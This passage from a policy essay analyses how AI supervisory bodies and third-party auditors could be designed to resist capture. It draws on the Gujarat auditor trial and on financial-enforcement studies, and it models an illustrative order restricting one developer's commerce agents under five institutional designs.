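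| Body | Who appoints its heads | Who can dismiss them | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Its own board and member firms | The board, or the SEC for stated reasons | Member firms |
| Hassabis's standards body | Not specified | Not specified | Mostly AI companies |
| Bessent's plan | Not public | Not public | Unclear in July 2026 |
| Gadinis's standards board, if it followed accounting | A foundation, subject to regulators' veto | The foundation | Fees from many companies, if it followed the American board |
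| Sunstein's commission | Presumably the president, with the Senate's consent | The president | Undecided, perhaps AI companies |
| Jayapal's charter authority | Presumably the president, with the Senate's consent | The president | Companies, through charter fees |
| New York's office | The department's head, whom the governor appoints | The department's head, whom the governor can dismiss | Apparently large AI developers |

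Members of Congress have also proposed giving the power to an existing department. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The department could then do openly, under a stated legal test, what it did to Anthropic in June through export controls. The decision would still belong to one official whom the president can dismiss.

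### Auditors whom the companies choose

An independent verification organization is a licensed private body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. Lawmakers in both parties like the idea because it requires few new officials. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the laws so far. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets a state agency designate organizations that show expertise, independence and documented testing methods, but developers don't have to use one. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to undergo a yearly audit for catastrophic risks. At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act would require an assessment every six months by an organization licensed through the Commerce Department.

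None of this necessarily stops a company from choosing its auditor. Suppose there are five honest, licensed auditors, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. If the company can try them one after another and publish only the favourable report, the chance that at least one passes the model is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), assuming their mistakes are independent.

An auditor who fails a model may lose the client, and there are only a handful of clients. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have let companies pay the evaluators who check their models, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have limited evaluators' access to details of their models and demanded results at very short notice. When Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, disputes soon arose over what the evaluators could publish.

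Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose standard contracts to prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before people can move between auditors and the companies they audit. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body Congress created after Enron. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, one of which was tested in a trial in India.

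### The Gujarat trial

Since a court order in 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

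They took 473 factories, left 240 under the old rules and put 233, chosen at random, under new ones for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the factory had no control over the money.
3. A separate team visited some factories again without warning and repeated the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

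Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from chimneys. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just under the limit.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly only where the new rules applied. This is strong evidence that the old rules caused the false reports, since the same firms could report honestly.

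The factories also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate reports. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its audits.

The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat visits or the accuracy pay. These measures might reinforce each other. For example, if an auditor gains 10 from pleasing a client and loses 100 when a repeat test exposes a false report, a 5% chance of a repeat test makes the expected loss 5, so the auditor does better by lying. If a central pool reduces the gain to 2, the same 5% chance is enough to keep the auditor honest.

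### From chimneys to AI models

When a company depends on a good report and chooses and pays the person who writes it, that person has almost the same conflict of interest whether the company makes dye or software. An audit pool would also be easy to fund, since a levy that already paid for a supervisor could pay for audits.

Gujarat's method of measurement carries over less well to AI. Its auditors compared an instrument reading with a legal limit, and a second team could repeat the reading. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models. If two honest teams can disagree about whether a model is deceptive, a repeat test can't easily show that one of them lied. Repeat tests would work better for narrow questions, such as whether an ordering agent ever exceeds its cap in a thousand simulated mornings.

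Random assignment also needs many evaluators. With five developers and four qualified evaluators, each evaluator would test the same companies repeatedly, and its staff might want jobs there. The central body could reduce this problem by hiring teams for one test at a time, but it would still draw on a small group of people who know each other.

The Gujarat reports also went to a regulator that could close a factory. California's designated organizations will have no such regulator to back them, and developers there can decline to be tested. I expect that assigning auditors at random from a pool would make reports in California more honest, but would not make models much safer until somebody can act on a bad report.

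Like the White House accord, even honest audits would test each company's agents separately and miss failures that spread between them. Kalkar and colleagues argue that an audit's finding should apply only to the version and setting tested. Developers have little reason to pay for tests of their agents together with a competitor's. A central pool could fund these tests, and a supervisor that ran the pool could choose which combinations to test using its own data on which shops use which model.

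## One order against a large AI firm, under five designs

Even when a report on a model is accurate, someone must decide what to do about it. Suppose a systemic supervisor learns that one leading developer's agents, which order stock, make payments and book deliveries for much of a country's economy, tend to copy one another under stress. The supervisor can order the developer to restrict them, for example by capping order sizes and requiring a person to approve large payments.

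Every number in this case is invented:

- Without the order, there is a 5% chance each year of a failure that would cost the country $200 billion.
- With the order, the chance falls to 3%.
- The order costs $1.5 billion for each year it stands, in lost sales and slower business.

Cutting the chance of a $200 billion loss by 2 percentage points is worth $4 billion a year. After costs, the public gains $2.5 billion a year, so the order is justified.

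### The supervisor's own choice

The head of the supervisor doesn't weigh the order exactly as the public would. In a simple model, she signs it if

a × (loss averted) > cost + D + R

Here a is the share of the benefit she gets credit for, D is the penalty she expects from being dismissed or overruled, and R is the funding she expects to lose. (In the first section, a stood for her share of the blame for an order.) D and R are in dollars so she can add them to the cost. If D is $0.5 billion, she would give up that much public benefit to avoid the risk to her job.

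Suppose a is 0.5, since few people would credit her with preventing a disaster. She then counts $2 billion of the $4 billion benefit, which is $0.5 billion more than the cost. If D and R together exceed $0.5 billion, she won't sign, and the public loses a net benefit of $2.5 billion a year.

Removing D and R doesn't fully solve the problem. With a at 0.5, she still signs only if the order averts more than $3 billion, twice what it costs. She would refuse an order that averted $2.5 billion, even if nobody could remove her from her job.

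### How enforcers treat large firms

The studies below give some idea of how much pressure affects enforcement, but they cover banks, brokers, power companies and taxpayers, not AI developers.

Steel's *Lobbying Against Enforcement* builds a theory around costs much like D and R. In the theory, a company under investigation spends money on politics so that bringing a case will hurt the regulator. Steel tests this on nearly two decades of SEC investigations and finds that companies under investigation raise their lobbying spending by about 32% and give more of their campaign money to incumbents and to party and committee leaders.

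The spending seems to reduce enforcement. *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (Lambert, 2019) finds that American bank regulators are 44.7% less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobby. Lobbyists may also give regulators useful information, but the banks that lobbied were riskier than the others, so that information is unlikely to have shown they were safe. *Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Maria Correia, 2014) finds that companies with long-standing political connections face fewer SEC actions and lower penalties. Contributions to politicians well placed to pressure the SEC had the largest effect. Correia's sample covered more than 7,300 corrections of company accounts, according to International Business Times.

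The pressure may work mainly at the top of an agency. *Quid Pro Quo?*, a study of SEC enforcement, finds no evidence that political connections affect whether staff open an investigation, but finds that lobbying affects whether commissioners bring a case. This supports publishing the engineers' findings before the head of an AI supervisor decides what to do.

Large firms also get milder treatment once a case begins. Stavros Gadinis, who now proposes a standards board for AI, examined cases up to April 2007 in *Evidence from SEC Enforcement Against Broker-Dealers* (2012). About 40% of actions against big brokerages targeted the company but no individual, compared with 10% for smaller ones. For the same violation and similar harm to investors, big firms and their employees were also less likely to be taken to court or banned from the industry. His earlier paper, *Is Investor Protection the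 Top Priority of SEC Enforcement?* (2009), found tentative signs that SEC officials favoured firms that might later hire them.

A gap in enforcement between large and small firms doesn't always mean favouritism. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the SEC was much less likely to charge the largest audit firms, but pointed out that those firms may do better audits.

Budget cuts can weaken enforcement against large firms, as they did at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Congress cut the agency's funding by about 20% after inflation between 2010 and 2018. The Congressional Budget Office's *Trends in the Internal Revenue Service’s Funding and Enforcement* reports that the number of specialists who handle the most complex audits fell by 35%, and that audit rates fell more steeply for large corporations than for small ones. The IRS audited almost every corporation with at least $20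 billion in assets in 2010 and about half of them in 2018, according to figures quoted by ITEP, a tax research group.

More recent cuts were faster. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections* reports that the agency's audit and collection staff shrank from 27,217 in autumn 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026. Audits of partnerships, which wealthy people often use, fell 76% between 2023 and 2025, according to NPR's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* (2026). But in audits of large corporations in 2025, auditors recommended about as much extra tax on average as in 2021 and 2022, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *Corporate audits remain high impact despite lower audit counts* (2026). The IRS seems to have dropped cases without becoming more lenient in the ones it kept.

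Legislators can influence an agency without cutting its budget. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) explains that government lawyers hold agencies to what legislators expected when they approved the money, for fear of cuts or new restrictions in the next spending bill.

Officials may go easy on a company to avoid criticism. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) describes a regulator who wants to do a good job but also cares about her reputation. The company knows its true costs and she doesn't, so it can threaten to publicise her mistakes when she has been too tough and keep quiet when she has been too generous. A regulator who doubts her own judgement then has a reason to be generous, even without a bribe. This corresponds to a low a in the model of the order.

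Leaver tested the theory on the state commissions that set American electricity prices. Longer terms should make commissioners softer if companies captured them with bribes, because a bribe would buy more years of favours, but bolder if they were afraid of criticism. She found that moving from five-year to six-year terms raised the annual chance of a price review by about 6 percentage points, and by about 12 points where operating costs were lowest. An extra year of term was worth roughly $20 a year to the average household. Long terms therefore seem to help at least this kind of regulator resist industry as well as politicians.

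Almost all these studies compare companies under the same kind of agency, so they can't show directly which design works best. Berry and Gersen explain in *Agency Design and Political Control* that enforcement by different agencies is nearly impossible to compare because there is no common measure. They studied federal spending instead, and found that politics influenced it more in agencies with more political appointees in senior posts.

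One index comes closer to comparing designs by scoring how well the law protected bank supervisors in 98 countries from 1999 to 2019, covering dismissal, rule-making and budgets. *Regulatory independence and financial stability* (Sowerbutts, 2025) reports that each extra point on the index is associated with a share of bad loans 0.4 percentage points lower. The association is weaker during crises, when it matters most. The World Bank's *Does the political independence of banking regulators and supervisors*, which discusses the same research, adds that independence can backfire where supervisors have too much power, possibly because it protects them from politicians but not from industry.

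### The same order under five designs

The values of a, D and R below are guesses. The cases in earlier sections indicate which should be large under each design, but not how large. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

| Design | a | D | R | Benefit she counts | Cost + D + R | Does she sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central-bank style | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Treasury-chaired council, if the company has friends in government | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.5 | No |
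| Agency with a yearly appropriation | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 | No |
| Agency with a levy that raises a fixed total | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Self-regulator paid for by five developers | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | No |

A central-bank style supervisor has long terms and its own income, so the benefit its head counts exceeds the cost plus D and R by $0.4 billion, and she signs the order. If a is 0.4, the benefit she counts is $1.6 billion, which only equals the cost plus D and R, so she waits, as the Fed did at Silicon Valley Bank. The value of a might be that low because staff must reach a consensus and nobody gets much credit for acting early.

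The Treasury Secretary gets a higher a because voters punish governments for financial crises. The result still depends on the president, who could forbid the order, much as Trump told his Treasury Secretary in 2017 not to vote for new designations. If the president had no strong view of the company and D fell to 0.3, the Secretary would sign. The model also makes the council look more decisive than it is, because the Secretary would need votes from enough other agency heads, each with their own D and R.

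The agency with a yearly appropriation could face a legislator like Senator Bond, who attacked Fannie Mae's regulator while controlling its budget. The agency's R falls once a scandal is public, as happened after Freddie Mac's false accounts came out. With R at 0.2, the head signs the order, but she would often need to sign before any scandal.

If the levy were a percentage of revenue instead of a fixed total, the order would cut the supervisor's income, and an R of 0.4 would be enough to stop her from signing. The levy-funded and appropriated agencies also both have a D of 0.2, which assumes for-cause protection. Since *Slaughter*, a new federal agency in the United States probably can't have that protection. If the company had allies in the White House and D rose to 1.0, the levy-funded head would face a total of $2.6 billion and would not sign, even with a secure income.

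The self-regulator depends on five payers, one of which is the target of the order. For a body with thousands of members, like FINRA, R might be only 0.05, and its head would sign the order. A low R doesn't show that FINRA is strict, however. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* quotes a law firm's finding that FINRA's formal actions fell by about 23% in 2025, while FINRA and its critics dispute how heavily the actions fall on small firms. But InvestmentNews' *Finra sanctions reform means larger firms could see tougher penalties* reports that FINRA removed its cap on fines for large brokerages.

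### When the supervisor is wrong

Suppose the order would avert only $1 billion of harm a year. It would still cost $1.5 billion a year, so the public would lose $0.5 billion each year it stayed in force. A head who knew this would not sign it under any of the designs as the table describes them, because she would count at most $0.6 billion of benefit.

She might sign by mistake if a misleading test made her believe that the order would avert $4 billion. The answers in the table would not change. The central-bank style supervisor and the levy-funded agency would sign, and the public would lose. The other three would refuse and save the public half a billion dollars a year, but for a bad reason, because D and R depend on how hard the company and its allies fight, and a company may fight a justified order just as hard as a mistaken one.

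Independence is therefore worth having only if the supervisor is right often enough. With these numbers, a justified order gains $2.5 billion a year and a mistaken one loses $0.5 billion. A supervisor who signs orders is better than one who never does if fewer than five in six of the orders are mistaken. If mistaken orders averted nothing, the limit would be five in eight.

The cost of a mistaken order also depends on how quickly somebody corrects it. One that stood for 15 months, as MetLife's designation did, would cost the public about $625 million. One that officials lifted after 18 days, like the ban on Anthropic's models, would cost about $25 million. But suspending a justified order for a month would cost the public about $208 million, five times as much as leaving a mistaken one in place for that long. A court would do better to hear the case quickly and let the order stand in the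 meantime, unless it has strong evidence that the order is mistaken.

Political control adds a different kind of error. Suppose the developer's chief executive has criticised the president, who wants the order signed regardless of how much harm it would prevent. D becomes negative, because the Treasury Secretary risks the job by refusing. With a at 0.6, the Secretary signs the unjustified order once the penalty for refusing is worth more than $0.9 billion. *Partisan Regulatory Actions* finds that the SEC was more likely to investigate companies whose politics differed from its own, and that more of those investigations were false alarms. The agency also missed more real misconduct at companies that shared its politics. A president's influence could therefore lead to unjustified orders against hostile firms and block justified ones against friendly firms.

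Rival developers on a self-regulator's board have a milder version of the same motive. They might resist strict rules that apply to all of them but willingly vote to restrict the most successful one.

The designs differ in who could stop an order of this kind.

| Design | Who can dismiss the head | Who can give instructions | Budget | Main capture risk | Who can correct a wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
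| Central-bank style | The government, for cause only | Nobody, on single decisions | Own income or a levy that recovers costs | Politicians appoint heads who share the industry's views | Courts; the legislature, by a new law |
| Treasury-chaired council | The president, at any time | The president, through the chair | Levy that the Treasury controls | Political, through companies' access to the president | Courts; the council itself; a new administration |
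| Agency with a yearly appropriation | The president at any time in the US; possibly for cause elsewhere | Whoever can dismiss the head | Yearly vote | Legislators close to the company | Courts; the legislature, within a year |
| Agency with a fixed levy | The president at any time in the US; possibly for cause elsewhere | Whoever can dismiss the head | Fixed total from firms, with a review every few years | Companies lobby over the terms of the levy | Courts; the legislature, at the review |
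| Industry-funded self-regulator | Its board, or the agency that oversees it | The overseeing agency, mainly through rules | Fees from members | Industry, especially with few members | The overseeing agency, on appeal; then courts |

### Where the cases agree and where they conflict

The clearest pattern across the cases is that pressure moves to the weakest protection. Funding outside the yearly budget vote did not protect the Office of Financial Research from the Treasury, or the consumer bureau from its own acting director. After reforms shielded central bankers from politics, their appointments became more political. In the model, the effects of the protections don't simply add up. For example, cutting R to zero changes nothing for a head whose D is 1.0.

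They also agree that examiners often see a problem long before anyone acts on it, as at Silicon Valley Bank and Washington Mutual.

The cases conflict on political control. The Treasury's veto helped to stop designations for years, while the White House acted against Anthropic in a single day. The difference probably came from what the people in office wanted at the time, so one guess for D can't represent the Treasury-chaired council.

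The evidence on fees is mixed too. Kisin and Manela link fees to leniency, but the OCC, which is also funded by fees, was stricter than the Office of Thrift Supervision.

The cases don't settle how much discretion a supervisor should have. Gadinis found that large firms did better at stages where officials had choices to make, which favours fixed rules. *Assessing the SEC's Role As Enforcer Against Financial Misconduct*, by Chen, Jia and colleagues, reaches a different conclusion. It uses a 2002 law that led to tougher treatment of large companies to estimate how the SEC weighs the harm from false accounts against the political and administrative cost of enforcement. When the paper simulated identical penalties for every company, enforcement became more expensive and accounts hardly improved. In another simulation, a 10% fall in the cost of enforcement raised penalties by 6% but reduced earnings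 manipulation by only 0.8%. Reducing D and R might likewise produce more orders without making agents much safer, if developers don't respond to them.

Another disagreement is over how close a supervisor should be to the firms. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) compares German banks before and after the European Central Bank took over supervising the largest ones in 2014. Banks use internal models to calculate a risk weight for each loan, which affects how much capital they must hold against it. National supervisors had let large banks report risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than small banks did for loans to the same company, even though the large banks lost more on those loans. The European supervisor removed this advantage, but it seemed to know less about the banks, whose models became worse at telling safer borrowers from riskier ones. Large banks also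 cut their riskiest lending, and smaller banks under national supervisors took on more of it.

A distant supervisor might therefore be fairer to small AI developers and harder for a national champion to influence, but also easier to mislead. It would need to watch whether customers of a restricted company moved to a smaller developer outside the supervisor's reach.

### What the model leaves out

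The model assumes the supervisor knows that the order would cut the chance of failure from 5% to 3%, but the developer knows far more about its agents than she does. She might only be able to say that the order would avert between $1 billion and $7 billion in losses. The middle of that range is still $4 billion, but a court like the one that heard MetLife's case would ask for the reasoning behind every figure.

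Without access to the model, she may never reach that stage. If the developer can refuse to let her engineers test its latest agents, as it can with Britain's institute, she has no finding to act on and does nothing, even if D and R are both zero. A developer that expects an unfavourable test would therefore gain more by delaying access than by lobbying against the order.

Staff matter for similar reasons. According to CFO Dive's account of a Tax Policy Center report, in 2019 the IRS ended 38% of its audits of corporations with more than $10 million in assets without changing the tax bill, compared with 11% for individuals. Outside experts blamed the companies' better-paid accountants and lawyers, though some of the companies may have paid the right amount. An AI supervisor with 40 engineers could easily lose an argument with a firm about a model that several hundred people built.

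A company's lawyers could also change whether she signs. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a court suspends the order on its first day. She then expects only 60% of both the benefit and the cost, so the $0.5 billion margin shrinks to $0.3 billion. D and R do not shrink, because the company is angry whether or not it wins. The levy-funded head, whose D and R total $0.3 billion, would no longer sign. The central-bank-style head still would, and might be the only one of the five who could withstand an occasional loss in court.

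The calculation also leaves out companies that are not subject to the order. If many of the developer's customers switched to a rival whose agents copied one another in the same way, the order might cut the chance of a failure only to 4%. It would still be worth making, since it would avert $2 billion at a cost of $1.5 billion. But with a at 0.5, the supervisor would count only $1 billion of that benefit and refuse to issue the order under every design, even with no D or R. An order covering all agents that do the same work would prevent this, but she would then have to deal with several angry companies at once.

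The model also leaves out the order's effect on other developers. If they see her restrict the largest company, they may cap their own agents before those agents become too widespread to suspend. Suppose two rivals do so, and each cap averts another $0.5 billion in harm at little cost. The order would then be worth $5 billion to the public before costs, but she would probably get no credit for the extra $1 billion because the rivals would say they had already planned the caps.
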